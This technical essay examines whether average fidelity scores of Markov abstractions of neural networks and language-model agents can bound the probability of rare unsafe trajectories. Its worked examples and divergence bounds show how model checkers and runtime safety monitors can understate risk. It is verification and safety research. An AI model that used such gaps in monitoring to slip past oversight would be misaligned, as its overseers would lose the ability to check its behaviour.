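# Average fidelity and rare unsafe trajectories in Markov abstractions of neural sequence models

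## What is a Markov abstraction of a neural model, and how is its fidelity scored?

A neural sequence model is a neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time. A recurrent network reads a film review word by word before classifying it. A language model writes text token by token (a token is a word or part of one), and an agent built around a language model chooses one action after another. Each step depends on an internal state of hundreds or thousands of numbers, or on the whole text so far, and there are too many possible states to examine them all. A Markov abstraction replaces them with a short list of situations and a table of probabilities for moving from one to another. The table is small enough for a model checker, a program that computes exact properties of finite systems, to calculate how likely a run is to end in disaster.

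The model checker's answer is about the table, and it applies to the network only to the extent that the two agree. As evidence of agreement, researchers have usually reported an average, for instance that the abstraction matched the network on 94% of test inputs. An average is sensible to report for many purposes, but it is much less clear what it establishes about extremely rare but very damaging trajectories (complete runs), which are often the reason for using a model checker.

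### A chain small enough to solve by hand

A discrete-time Markov chain consists of a finite set of states, a starting state and, for each state, a row of probabilities, summing to one, for which state comes next. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) also includes in its formal definition a labelling that marks states with properties of interest, such as "unsafe". "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state, not on how the system got there.

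*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a safety monitor for agents, describes a household agent that has to cook dinner and must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A toy version needs only four states. The probabilities below are invented.

| From | to attended | to away | to off | to unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| attended (stove on, agent in the kitchen) | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0 |
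| away (stove on, agent elsewhere) | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| off (dinner over, stove off) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| unsafe (away for more than ten minutes) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The reachability probability of a set of states is the probability that a run ever enters it. For the unsafe state, the table shows that this probability is 0.01 from "away". If x is the probability from "attended", the agent can stay at the stove, with probability 0.80, and face x again, or leave, with probability 0.01, and face the 0.01 risk. So x = 0.80x + 0.01 × 0.01, which gives x = 0.0001 / 0.20 = 0.0005, or one dinner in 2,000. With a limit of H steps, the probability is slightly lower, 0.0005 × (1 − 0.8^(H−1)), or about 0.00043 for ten steps.

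A model checker such as PRISM or Storm does the same for chains with thousands of states, using one equation per state. It takes the chain and a query in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a formal language for statements about runs. Given the query `P=? [F unsafe]`, it computes the probability that a run eventually reaches a state labelled "unsafe", which is 0.0005 here. The monitor from Wang, Poskitt and colleagues instead computes the probability that a run stays safe, which is 0.9995 for this chain, and intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold.

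Except in queries, P denotes the network's distribution over trajectories, with the environment included where the network acts as an agent. Q is the abstraction's distribution over trajectories, B is the set of unsafe trajectories, and H is the number of steps in a run. A model checker computes Q(B), but a safety engineer wants to know P(B).

### Grouping the network's states

An abstraction function assigns every concrete situation of the network to one state of the chain. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues build theirs from yes-or-no properties chosen by a domain expert, such as whether the stove is on or whether the agent is in the kitchen. With n properties, there are at most 2^n states. Transition probabilities come mainly from counting transitions in recorded runs. In their stove chain, the stove came on next in 31 of the 184 recorded transitions out of the state "stove off, agent in the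 kitchen", so that transition has a probability of 16.85%.

A recurrent network's internal states are vectors without named properties, so an abstraction has to group them by their geometry. In *DeepCruiser*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2018) mapped a speech recogniser's internal states to find out which ones a set of tests had visited. They projected the vectors onto the k directions along which they vary most and divided each direction into m equal intervals. Each of the resulting m^k cells is an abstract state.

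A language model that reads at most the last K tokens can in principle be represented exactly as a Markov chain. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) proves that if those K tokens are taken as the state, the resulting sequence of states is a Markov chain. The full chain is too large to use, since even a vocabulary of 53 tokens and a length of 20 allow 53^20 sequences, about 3 × 10^34. Any chain that fits in a computer therefore merges states or leaves some out. Merging makes the Markov property an assumption, because two states in one group may have quite different futures, while the chain gives both the same blended probabilities for what comes next.

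### One extraction from start to finish

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*, carried out the whole procedure on recurrent classifiers. The classifiers were single-layer LSTMs and GRUs, two kinds of recurrent network with a built-in memory, and they sorted short strings and film reviews into two classes. These networks are now of historical interest, but the procedure is still a good example because every stage is explicit and later work has kept much of its outline.

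They first passed every training text through the network and recorded the hidden state, a vector of 512 numbers, after each word. They then sorted the vectors into K clusters with k-means, an algorithm that looks for K centres such that each vector lies close to the centre of its own cluster. Each text becomes a short string of cluster numbers with the network's label at the end. In one example, a review concedes that the film is no classic, then calls it a fine little appetiser. Removing common words leaves nine, and with two clusters the trace is start, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, positive. The trace switches from cluster 1 to cluster 0 at the word "fine".

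The next stage turns these traces into a probabilistic automaton, which is a Markov chain with a symbol on each transition. Dong and colleagues arranged the traces in a tree, where each node represents a distinct prefix and records how many traces begin with it. AAlergia, a learning algorithm from 2011, then merged nodes whose continuations looked statistically similar. The remaining nodes became the automaton's states, and the counts were converted into transition probabilities. In their example, 80 traces start with the symbol a. Of these, 50 continue with a and 30 with b, so the two transitions have probabilities 0.625 and 0.375.

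Adding clusters usually makes the automaton match the network more closely but also makes it harder to read. For reviews from the film site IMDB, the automaton had 5 states with two clusters and 1,505 with ten. Dong and colleagues let the user set a required fidelity. They built an automaton with two clusters (K = 2), measured its agreement with the network, and repeated this with one more cluster each time until the automaton reached the required fidelity or time ran out. Because the score determines when construction stops, an error that it does not measure will not cause the procedure to add clusters.

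To label a new text with the automaton, they ran the text through the network, mapped the hidden states to clusters, and followed the matching transitions from the start state. A model checker then computed the probability of reaching each label from the state where this walk ended, and the more probable label was the prediction. For the review above, the probabilities were 0.8463 for positive and 0.1537 for negative.

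### What 94.29% measured

Write A(x) for the automaton's label on input x, R(x) for the network's label, and T for the test set. Then

Fidelity = (number of x in T with A(x) = R(x)) / (number of x in T).

In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) had already defined this quantity for deterministic automata and distinguished it from accuracy, meaning agreement with the true label. The two can differ considerably. On Rotten Tomatoes reviews, the LSTM of Dong and colleagues was 77.46% accurate and the automaton 76.01%, but the automaton's fidelity to the LSTM was 93.49%. The automaton therefore reproduced most of the network's mistakes, as a good model of the network should.

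Dong and colleagues extracted automata from twenty networks, two architectures on each of ten datasets: seven small artificial grammars, strings of balanced and unbalanced parentheses, and the two collections of reviews. With a target fidelity of 99% and a time limit of 400 seconds, the average fidelity was 94.29%. Fidelity for individual automata ranged from 85.5% to 100%, and only three of the twenty reached 99% on the test sets.

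They also compared their automata with an older method that clusters hidden states in the same way but keeps only the most frequent transition. As they varied the number of clusters, the probabilistic automata scored 94% against 64% on the grammars, 85% against 55% on the parentheses, 89% against 64% on Rotten Tomatoes and 96% against 62% on IMDB. These gaps of 25 to 34 points suggest that the less frequent transitions matter even for an average. Another method, which builds a deterministic automaton by querying the network, scored 3.39 points higher than theirs on the artificial datasets but timed out on the reviews.

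Researchers have continued to use the same kind of score. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) reported that the abstracted models in *DeepSeer*, their debugging tool for recurrent networks, agreed with the originals on 99%, 97% and 85% of test data in three language tasks. They took this to imply that the abstractions faithfully represent the networks' behaviour.

Whether it does imply that depends on which behaviour is meant. The automaton of Dong and colleagues makes its prediction from the network's own hidden-state trace. They note this, and it is not a defect for their purpose of interpretation. But by the last word a classifier's hidden state usually settles the label, which leaves the automaton little to predict. The fidelity calculation doesn't use the probability that the automaton assigns to the sequence of clusters. That probability could be wrong by a factor of a thousand without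 changing the fidelity, as long as the walk ended in a state where the right label was the most probable. Only the ranking of the labels in that state counts, so an automaton that gave the review a 0.51 probability of being positive would have scored as well as the one that gave it 0.8463.

A reachability query runs the chain from its start state, without a trace to follow, and adds up the probabilities of the trajectories that reach a target state. An abstraction can have high label agreement and still get these probabilities badly wrong. What the probabilities describe also depends on the model. A trained classifier is deterministic, so the probabilities in its automaton describe the mix of texts in the training set and would change with a different mix. For a language model that samples its output, they describe the randomness of the model itself.

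### Three kinds of average score

Label agreement compares one verdict per input. Other researchers have compared probabilities, either step by step or over whole trajectories. The three kinds of score are easy to confuse because each is often called fidelity or fit.

A per-step score compares the network's and the abstraction's probabilities for the next symbol after each prefix, the part of a sequence that has already appeared. The usual measure is the KL divergence, the average of log(p/q) under p, where p and q are the two distributions. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and is zero when the distributions are identical. Cruder measures compare only the most likely symbols. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, extracted probabilistic automata from recurrent networks, including language models,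 and scored them by word error rate and normalised discounted cumulative gain. Word error rate is the share of prefixes at which the two models' most likely next symbols differ. Normalised discounted cumulative gain adds up the network's probabilities for the abstraction's top few symbols, with less weight for lower-ranked ones, and divides by the same sum for the network's own top few. A symbol that is very unlikely under both models has almost no effect on either of these two scores.

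A whole-trajectory score compares P and Q directly, using the KL divergence or the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that they give to any one event. *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, by Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018), reports both per-prefix and per-string scores. It sums the KL divergence over an evaluation set of either 1,000 test strings or 2,000 strings generated by the network, so strings outside the set contribute nothing. *Approximating probabilistic models as weighted finite automata* (2019) fits its automaton by minimising the KL divergence. *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?* (2024) argues for comparing distributions because a language model is a probability distribution, and tests of whether it accepts the right strings treat it as a classifier.

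The stove chain can be used to compare the three. Suppose the table above describes the network, and the abstraction is identical except that the agent, once away, overstays with probability 0.02 instead of 0.01.

- Label agreement is 100%, if the label is the more probable ending, because both chains favour "off" from "attended" and from "away".
- Per-step divergence is zero at "attended" and 0.0031 nats at "away". Since a run spends about five steps in the first situation and visits the second only one time in twenty, the average is about 0.00003 nats per step.
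- Over whole trajectories, the KL divergence is 0.00016 nats and the total variation distance 0.0005.

All of these would pass for an excellent fit. Q(B) is 0.001, and P(B) is 0.0005.

The whole-trajectory KL divergence between P and Q equals the sum of the per-step divergences along a run, averaged over runs that the network generates. Small per-step divergences can therefore add up over a long run, so that 0.001 nats per step becomes 1 nat after 1,000 steps. Label agreement has no such link to either divergence. All three scores are average-case measures, so a disagreement counts in proportion to how often it occurs on the test inputs or in the network's own runs. None of them bounds the disagreement for every input, prefix or trajectory in a stated set, which worst-case fidelity would require.

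### From recurrent networks to agents

By 2025 and 2026, researchers were applying the approach to language models, where the states of the chain can be pieces of text. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) unroll a model's output token by token and analyze the resulting chain with PRISM. One of the models they study is a small GPT-2 that plans manufacturing operations for machine parts. A version trained on 15% of the data got every test sequence right but still assigned more than 9% of its probability to completions that never appear under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. A system that samples its output will eventually produce some of these completions, and test accuracy did not reveal them.

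Other work treats the language model as a decision-maker. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) represents the environment as a Markov decision process, which is a Markov model with choices left open. The language model makes each choice from the current state alone, so the result is an ordinary Markov chain that Storm can check. This method needs a formal model of the environment beforehand, which generally doesn't exist for an agent working on the web or in a company's files. In those settings, researchers rely on recorded runs, as Wang, Poskitt and colleagues did.

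*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) does so too, with a pipeline that clusters the steps of an agent's runs, counts transitions and ends every run in success or failure. Its main score is a whole-trajectory score, but it covers only one feature, the time to success. For every number of steps d, the pipeline compares the chain's probability of success within d steps with the share of held-out runs that succeeded by then. Over seven controlled collections of runs, the largest gap was 0.053, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check on whether two samples could come from the same distribution, found no significant mismatch in any of them. These results are decent evidence about ordinary reliability on simulated data, and the paper leaves runs from real benchmarks for later work. They provide very little evidence about an event like the stove fire, because a gap of 0.053 is about a hundred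 times the toy chain's entire unsafe probability.

### Rare and safety-critical

A trajectory is safety-critical because of the harm at its end, however improbable the trajectory is. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, gives the examples of a misconfigured deployment, a wrong recommendation of medication, an unauthorised payment and a collision. Running the agent again can't undo any of these. The harm also tends to come from the sequence more than from any single step. Turning on a stove and fetching a parcel from the porch are each fine alone, but together they can leave a lit stove unattended. Dantas and colleagues find that runtime monitoring, which checks an agent while it acts, is the most mature way of enforcing safety, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons, so they can miss danger that builds up over many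 steps.

Whether unsafe trajectories count as rare depends on the number of runs. In the stove chain, P(B) is 0.0005, so 1,000 recorded dinners have a 61% chance of containing no unsafe one. If they contain none, a score computed on them would not test the abstraction on any unsafe trajectory. A million dinners in customers' homes would contain about 500 unsafe ones.

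## What does a high average score prove about a rare unsafe trajectory?

Suppose an abstraction agrees with its network on 99% of inputs, and the test set was large enough that sampling error is negligible. This agreement limits the absolute error in the abstraction's estimate of the probability of an unsafe run. But when unsafe runs are rare, that limit is far larger than the probability the safety engineer wants to know.

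### What label agreement bounds

Let both models label every input safe or unsafe, and let e be the share of inputs on which their labels differ. Any input that only one of the two models labels unsafe belongs to that share, so the two unsafe shares can differ by at most e:

|P(B) − Q(B)| ≤ e

If the abstraction agrees with the network on 99% of inputs and labels fewer than 1% unsafe, the network labels fewer than 2% unsafe. This level of agreement can't prove that the network's unsafe rate is below one in a million, because the network could still label 1% of inputs unsafe even if the abstraction labels none. The automata of Dong and colleagues agreed with their networks on 94.29% of inputs on average, so an automaton with that level of agreement could miss every unsafe case even if the network labelled 5.71% of inputs unsafe.

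This bound applies when Q(B) is the share of inputs that the abstraction labels unsafe while both models process the same inputs. A reachability query gives a different number because it runs the chain without the network's trace. The bound covers that number only if we pair complete runs of the chain with complete runs of the network and let e be the share of pairs in which only one run ends unsafe. The smallest possible share of pairs whose trajectories differ at all equals the total variation distance between the two models' trajectory distributions.

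The average also leaves open how the abstraction treats the unsafe inputs themselves. Let m be the share of unsafe inputs that it labels safe, and f the share of safe inputs that it labels unsafe. Then

e = P(B) × m + (1 − P(B)) × f

and m can be at most e / P(B). If one input in five is unsafe and e is 0.01, the abstraction misses at most 5% of the unsafe ones. Once P(B) is no larger than e, the formula no longer limits m, and the abstraction may be wrong on every unsafe input. For the stove agent, an abstraction that predicts a safe dinner every time is right about 1,999 dinners in 2,000, which is a fidelity of 99.95%. To guarantee a miss rate below 10% for an event with a probability of one in a million, the fidelity would have to be 99.99999%.

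Some scores don't support even the absolute bound. Engineers who estimate the failure probability of a structure often replace a slow simulation with a surrogate, a faster formula fitted to the simulation's output, and count a failure whenever the output falls below zero. *Evaluation of failure probability via surrogate models* (Li and Xiu, 2010) gives an example in which the true output is zero everywhere, so nothing fails, and the surrogate's output is −1/N. The surrogate's error is only 1/N, but its failure probability is 1 however large N is. In another example, a polynomial approximation to a step function gives a failure probability of about 3/4 when the true value is 1/2, however many terms the polynomial has.

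Both examples put at least half of the inputs exactly on the threshold, which is unlikely in a real system. But when failures are rare, even a few inputs near the threshold can spoil the estimate. If one input in a million fails and another ten in a million lie within the surrogate's error of the threshold, the estimate could be eleven times the true rate. *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (2026) gives the same warning about surrogates fitted to too few or badly placed samples. Li and Xiu address the problem by running the original system whenever the surrogate's output is close to the threshold, and their proof again limits the absolute error. For Markov abstractions, this means that closeness between hidden states, or between any other numbers inside the models, does not guarantee agreement about which runs are unsafe.

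### Small divergences over many steps

A per-step KL divergence leads to a similar bound by a longer route. If it averages d nats over the H steps of the network's runs, the divergence over whole trajectories is D = H × d. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts this into a limit on the total variation distance, and so on the error for any event:

|P(B) − Q(B)| ≤ √(D/2)

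With 0.001 nats per step and 100 steps, D is 0.1 and the limit is √0.05, or about 0.22. Although the fit looks very good at each step, the limit still allows an error of about 22 percentage points over the run. At 2,000 steps the limit reaches 1 and is uninformative. For a limit of one in a million, D would have to be 2 × 10^−12 nats for the whole run.

Pinsker's inequality has to hold for every event, including those with a probability near one half, which makes it a blunt tool for rare ones. A sharper inequality comes from sorting all trajectories into two classes, unsafe and safe. Merging outcomes can't increase a KL divergence, so with p for P(B) and q for Q(B),

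p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ D

If the model checker computes a Q(B) of 10^−8 for the same 100-step abstraction, with D = 0.1, the two-class inequality limits P(B) to about 0.8%. This bound is much tighter than 22%, but it is still about 800,000 times Q(B). With this Q(B), showing that P(B) is below one in a million would require D to be no more than about 0.0000036 nats.

### A ten-thousandfold error for 0.0008 nats

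The two-class inequality can hold with equality, which makes it easy to construct a bad abstraction with an excellent score. Let the network's unsafe runs have a total probability of 10^−4. Divide the probability of each of them by 10,000, and scale up the safe runs very slightly so that everything still sums to one. The result is an abstraction with a Q(B) of 10^−8, and its divergence from the network is

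D = 10^−4 × ln(10^−4/10^−8) + 0.9999 × ln(0.9999/0.99999999) ≈ 0.00092 − 0.00010 = 0.00082 nats

That is 0.000008 nats per step over 100 steps. The total variation distance is 0.0001, and with suitable pairing the labels agree on 99.99% of runs. In a million runs, the network would produce about 100 unsafe ones. The abstraction predicts 0.01, or one unsafe run in a hundred such batches.

A single wrong transition probability can cause this. In the stove chain, suppose the agent overstays with probability 0.002 once it is away, but the abstraction's table gives that transition a probability of 0.0000002 and has all other entries correct. The unsafe probabilities are again 10^−4 for the agent and 10^−8 for the abstraction, and the divergence is again 0.00082 nats.

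D is so low because the logarithm shrinks a factor of 10,000 to 9.2, and the average then multiplies this by the probability of the event. Even a much larger error, with a Q(B) of 10^−20 that would make the event practically impossible, raises D to only 0.0036 nats.

The figures above are exact, so these results don't come from having too little test data. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a test set sampled from a grammar may miss improbable strings, and it uses test sets that contain every string up to a certain length, weighted by true probability. This avoids missing any string within that length, but the weights are the same as in the calculation above, so a string with a probability of 10^−4 still has a weight of 10^−4.

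When there are also few samples, a score can favour a model that never produces rare outcomes. *Sample What You Say* (2026) gives an example in which one common outcome has a probability of 90% and many rare ones share the remaining 10%. Each rare outcome has about a 90% chance of being absent from the batch of samples used for scoring. The score is the expected total variation distance between the batch and the true distribution, so lower is better. A model that always produces the common outcome scores 0.1, which is better than the 0.1056 for samples from the true distribution itself.

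### How small the average has to be

The same inequality also leads to a guarantee. Its second term is never less than −p, so p ln(p/q) is at most D + p. Rearranged, this is

Q(B) ≥ P(B) × exp(−(1 + D/P(B)))

When P(B) is 10^−4 and D is 0.00082, the formula gives a lower bound of 10^−8 on Q(B). This nearly equals Q(B) in the constructed example, so no general bound could be much higher at these values.

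The answer depends on the ratio of D to P(B). The table below comes from solving the two-class inequality without the simplification, for a small P(B).

| D divided by P(B) | Abstraction may understate P(B) by a factor of up to | Abstraction may overstate P(B) by a factor of up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.16 | 1.15 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 14 |
| 100 | about 10^44 | 106 |

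An average divergence D limits the relative error in an event's probability when D is about as small as that probability, or smaller. As D grows past that point, it very quickly stops limiting how far the abstraction can understate the probability. In the previous section's stove chain, the unsafe probability P(B) was 0.0005 and the abstraction doubled it. D was 0.00016 nats, about a third of P(B), so the abstraction could not have overstated the probability by much more than that factor of two. For an event with a probability of one in a million, D would have to be about a millionth of a nat for the whole run, and a divergence that small is hard to measure.

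An engineer who doesn't know P(B) can still judge an estimate of it by using a safety threshold in its place. Suppose P(B) must stay below 10^−4 and D is known to be at most 10^−4 nats. If P(B) were 10^−4 or more, Q(B) would have to be at least 0.000016. So if a model checker finds that Q(B) is below 0.000016, this proves that the network meets the requirement.

### Which distribution comes first

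All of this uses KL(P‖Q), the average log ratio over the network's runs. One can estimate it by generating runs with the network and computing their probabilities under both models. Generating the runs with the abstraction instead gives KL(Q‖P), which is worse for this purpose. For the ten-thousandfold error, KL(Q‖P) is 0.0001 nats, about an eighth of KL(P‖Q).

The two divergences differ most when the abstraction leaves out the unsafe state entirely. KL(P‖Q) is then infinite, because the network can produce runs that have zero probability under the abstraction. KL(Q‖P) stays at about 0.0001 nats, because it averages only over runs the abstraction generates, and none of these include the unsafe state.

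In practice, the infinite penalty protects less than it appears to, because a test set without an unsafe run still gives a finite score. Researchers also tend to replace zero probabilities with small positive ones. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, for instance, adds 10^−10 to zero probabilities in its evaluation so that scores stay finite. If smoothing of that size gave the missing unsafe event a Q(B) of 10^−10, the penalty for omitting it would drop from infinity to 0.0013 nats.

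Even with the network first, the table shows a much looser limit on understatement than on overstatement once D exceeds P(B). Safety needs the tighter limit on understatement, because understating a risk can lead someone to deploy a dangerous system.

Mathematicians who study rare events have identified the same weakness. Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, write that the standard formula based on KL divergence gives tight bounds for ordinary probabilities but is not useful for rare events, where it is usually the relative error that counts. They replace it with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures with a parameter α. At α = 1 it equals the KL divergence, and larger values give more weight to trajectories whose probability the abstraction greatly understates. For α = 2, their inequality becomes

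P(B) ≤ √(Q(B) × M)

where M is the average of the ratio P/Q itself, without the logarithm, over the network's runs.

In the constructed example, M is almost exactly 2, compared with 1 for a perfect abstraction. The bound is √(2 × 10^−8), or 0.00014, which is close to the true probability of 0.0001 even though the abstraction's probability for B is 10^−8. The bound is looser when the abstraction is good: when M is 1, it shows only that P(B) is at most the square root of Q(B). A tighter bound requires a larger α and averages of higher powers of the ratio.

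Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019) explain in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* that controlling the mean of the log ratio is enough for ordinary quantities, but rare events require controlling all its moments. Their upper bound on the true probability needs the divergence with the true model as the first argument, and their lower bound needs the reverse order. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, use the same family of divergences to bound how much a rare event's probability can change when a model's parameters change.

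M is still hard to measure. In the example, M is 2 instead of 1 because of one run in 10,000, on which the ratio is about 10,000. A test set without such a run would give an M of about 1, which would make the computed bound false. Birrell and colleagues illustrate the general difficulty with a model of battery life fitted to 124 failure times, very few of which are in the tails.

### Do fitted models understate rare sequences?

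An invented abstraction shows what errors an average score permits, but testing whether models fitted to data make such errors requires a case where the true probabilities are known. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) created one in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, though they were studying how language models learn languages, not how abstractions represent networks. Since nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, they trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language, so every sequence had an exact probability. Because one neural network was learning another from samples, the experiment is closer to the case of an abstraction than its subject suggests. However, the learners had over 100 million parameters and were nothing like a small table of states.

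LeBrun and colleagues trained an LSTM and several sizes of GPT-2, each on a million sequences from the artificial language. They then drew another 500,000 sequences and compared the log probability each model assigned to them with the true log probability. The models assigned too low a probability to most of the new sequences, and the shortfall grew faster than linearly as sequences became rarer.

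Over sequences drawn from the true distribution, the average of this log difference is minus the KL divergence, so it must be negative for any imperfect model. The growth in error with rarity is more informative, but it could still have a simple cause, since longer sequences are rarer and small errors build up along them. LeBrun and colleagues checked this by multiplying the average error per token by the length of the sequence. The observed error on long sequences was larger than that, so compounding doesn't explain all of it.

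Increasing the training data to 30 million sequences reduced the errors, but they levelled off before reaching zero. For the medium-sized GPT-2, mean perplexity, a standard average score for language models (lower is better), fell from 25.42 to 21.60. If these means are treated as ordinary perplexities, the difference is about 0.16 nats per token. That is about 200 times what the ten-thousandfold error above added to the loss over an entire trajectory, so ordinary gains in the average would hide a change of that kind in the tail.

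After about five passes through the same million sequences, the medium-sized model assigned almost exactly the right probability to sequences it had seen, however rare, but still assigned too little to unseen ones. A model's agreement with the runs it was built from is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on rare runs that were not among them.

To find where the missing probability went, LeBrun and colleagues applied up to 30 random edits to each test sequence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens, and scored the resulting 15 million sequences. The learner gave too little probability to rare sequences typical of the language and, as the edits accumulated, too much to the garbled ones. An agent's unsafe run might resemble either kind, so the experiment doesn't show whether an abstraction would understate or overstate its probability.

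These models were small and are now long out of date, and LeBrun and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial language is probably less structured than a natural one. If anything, they expected this to make the task easier, along with the GPT-2 learners being in the same class as the model that generated the language.

Later evidence on related questions is mixed. *When Graph Language Models Go Beyond Memorization* (2026) compares how often patterns occur in training graphs and in model-generated graphs. On the MUTAG dataset, the rank correlation was 0.911 for frequent patterns and 0.420 for rare ones. Across the benchmark datasets, 13% to 22% of the probability mass among rare patterns was missing from the generated graphs, compared with at most 0.8% among more common patterns. Some rare patterns never appeared. The analysis uses a single training seed, but the gap is large on every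 dataset.

*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports a less uniform result from comparing the Pythia language models with people who filled in the next word of a sentence. The models gave words that three in four people chose a probability of only about 0.25, but their probabilities for words that one person in a hundred chose were about right on average. One in a hundred is not very rare, and the comparison covers single words rather than trajectories, but it is still a reason not to assume that models always understate rare outcomes. On the evidence so far, this error is common in fitted models, and an average score cannot rule it out for a particular abstraction.

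### Where an average is good enough

An average score can answer many questions about an agent when the events concerned are not rare. For example, if an outcome has a probability of 5% and an abstraction has a divergence of 0.001 nats over the whole run, the two-class inequality puts Q(B) between 4.1% and 6.0%. That is accurate enough for most decisions about cost or reliability.

A loose threshold helps in the same way, because we can check the requirement without examining rare trajectories. For example, a delivery service may need its agent to finish at least 90% of its jobs. If an abstraction with a total variation distance of at most 0.02 gives 95%, the true figure is at least 93%, which meets the requirement.

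Average scores can also help show which of two versions of an agent is safer when failures are common. Suppose that the versions fail in 12% and 6% of runs according to their abstractions, and that each abstraction is accurate to within one percentage point. The true difference is at least four points, so the ranking is certain. If the two figures were 10^−5 and 10^−6, the same accuracy would not show which version is safer. Two abstractions built in the same way from similar data might share their errors and therefore still rank the versions correctly. That is a reasonable working assumption when both versions reach the unsafe state by the same route, but it needs separate evidence, because two abstractions can have identical average scores even if only one of them omits that route.

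## How does building an abstraction lose rare trajectories?

An abstraction can omit a route to the unsafe state and still have an excellent average score if the route is rare. Dong and colleagues wanted automata small enough for people to read, and such omissions follow fairly naturally from that purpose. They compare their approach to human reasoning, which simplifies complex systems by skipping improbable cases. Rare behaviour can disappear when they group the hidden states, merge the nodes of the tree, or count transitions, and the remedy depends on which step removed it.

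### Clusters follow the common states

K-means chooses clusters by minimising a total over all recorded hidden states. In the version that Dong and colleagues give, the total is

Σ_k N_k × Σ_h ‖h − c_k‖²

where c_k is the centre of cluster k, N_k is the number of vectors in the cluster, and the inner sum runs over those vectors. The standard version leaves out N_k. In both versions, a region that the network visits 10,000 times contributes 10,000 terms, and a region that it visits ten times contributes ten.

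Suppose that 50,000 vectors lie at 0 on a line, another 50,000 lie at 1, and ten rare ones lie at 10. With two clusters, k-means could give the rare vectors their own cluster and put all the common ones together. In the standard version, the sum of squared distances would then be 100,000 × 0.5² = 25,000. Grouping the rare vectors with those at 1 gives a sum of only about 10 × 9² = 810, so this is the better solution, even though the rare vectors are nine times as far from that group as the two common groups are from each other. The rare vectors would get their own cluster only if they were more than 50 away from the group at 1, or more than 71 with the factor N_k. A third cluster would solve the problem here. But real hidden states are more spread out, so extra clusters may only divide the common regions more finely, and the procedure stops adding clusters once label agreement is high enough.

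The grid in *DeepCruiser* is better in one respect, because its cells have equal widths and a vector far from the others gets its own cell however rarely the network produces it. But Du, Xie and colleagues first discard the directions along which the vectors vary least, and rare vectors add little to the variance. If the ten rare vectors differed from the others by 9 units along a separate direction, the variance in that direction would be about 0.008, compared with 0.25 for the direction that separates the two common groups. A grid that kept only the direction with the most variance would not separate the rare vectors from the others.

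Distance between hidden states is also an imperfect guide to danger, since Dong and colleagues only assume that nearby states behave similarly. An engineer can instead define the abstract states using predicates (yes-or-no properties) from the safety requirement, such as whether the agent has been away from a lit stove for more than five minutes. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Probabilistic Automata for Model Checking*, tested a similar idea on a ring of processes, each holding a bit. Two neighbours with equal bits form a "token", and the ring is stable when only one token is left. They learned one model from all the bits and another from only the number of tokens and whether the ring was stable, then compared each model's distribution of the time to stability with the true one. With seven processes and 320 recorded symbols, the token model was closer, with a total variation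 distance of 0.121 compared with 0.540 for the complete model. With 10,000 symbols, the two were nearly equal, at 0.038 and 0.033 respectively.

Choosing states to suit the question therefore helped most when data were scarce, as they usually are for rare events. But stabilisation is not rare, so the experiment doesn't show how well such a model estimates an event with a probability of one in a million.

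### Keeping only the most frequent transition

Hou and Zhou's older method, which Dong and colleagues used as a baseline, keeps only the most frequent transitions. In the stove chain, the most frequent transition from "attended" is back to "attended", with probability 0.80. Keeping only that transition makes the agent stay at the stove forever, so the unsafe probability is zero. Keeping the two most frequent transitions lets dinner end, but the agent still never leaves the kitchen with the stove on, because that transition has probability 0.01.

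The remedy is to keep every observed transition and its count, as Dong and colleagues do. If engineers have to shorten the table, they can at least add up the probability of the transitions they remove. Proofs about language models with pruned outputs bound the error in the same way.

### A merging test that hardly ever separates rare states

In AAlergia, two nodes n and n′ of the tree of traces pass the merging test if they have the same last symbol and if, for every continuation π,

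|P(n, π) − P(n′, π)| < √(6ε ln F(n) / F(n)) + √(6ε ln F(n′) / F(n′))

Here P(n, π) is the probability of the continuation π from node n, F(n) is the number of recorded traces that reach n, and ε is a constant, which Dong and colleagues set to 64. The right-hand side is the tolerance, which is meant to be large when there are few data, because two small samples from the same distribution can look quite different.

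With a constant of 64, the tolerance is so large that the test often has no effect. The left-hand side is a difference between two probabilities, so it can't exceed 1. A node with 100 visits contributes √(384 × 4.605 / 100), or about 4.2, to the right-hand side. Any node with 2 to 3,085 visits contributes more than 1, so it passes the distribution test against every other node, and the algorithm merges it with the first one it finds that has the same last symbol.

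The original AAlergia paper, by Mao and colleagues, confirms this reading. It gives the same formula, and its algorithm accepts a pair of nodes immediately if the tolerance is greater than the starting probabilities, which are both 1. Neither paper gives the base of the logarithm. If it were 10 instead of e, the range would end at 1,179 visits.

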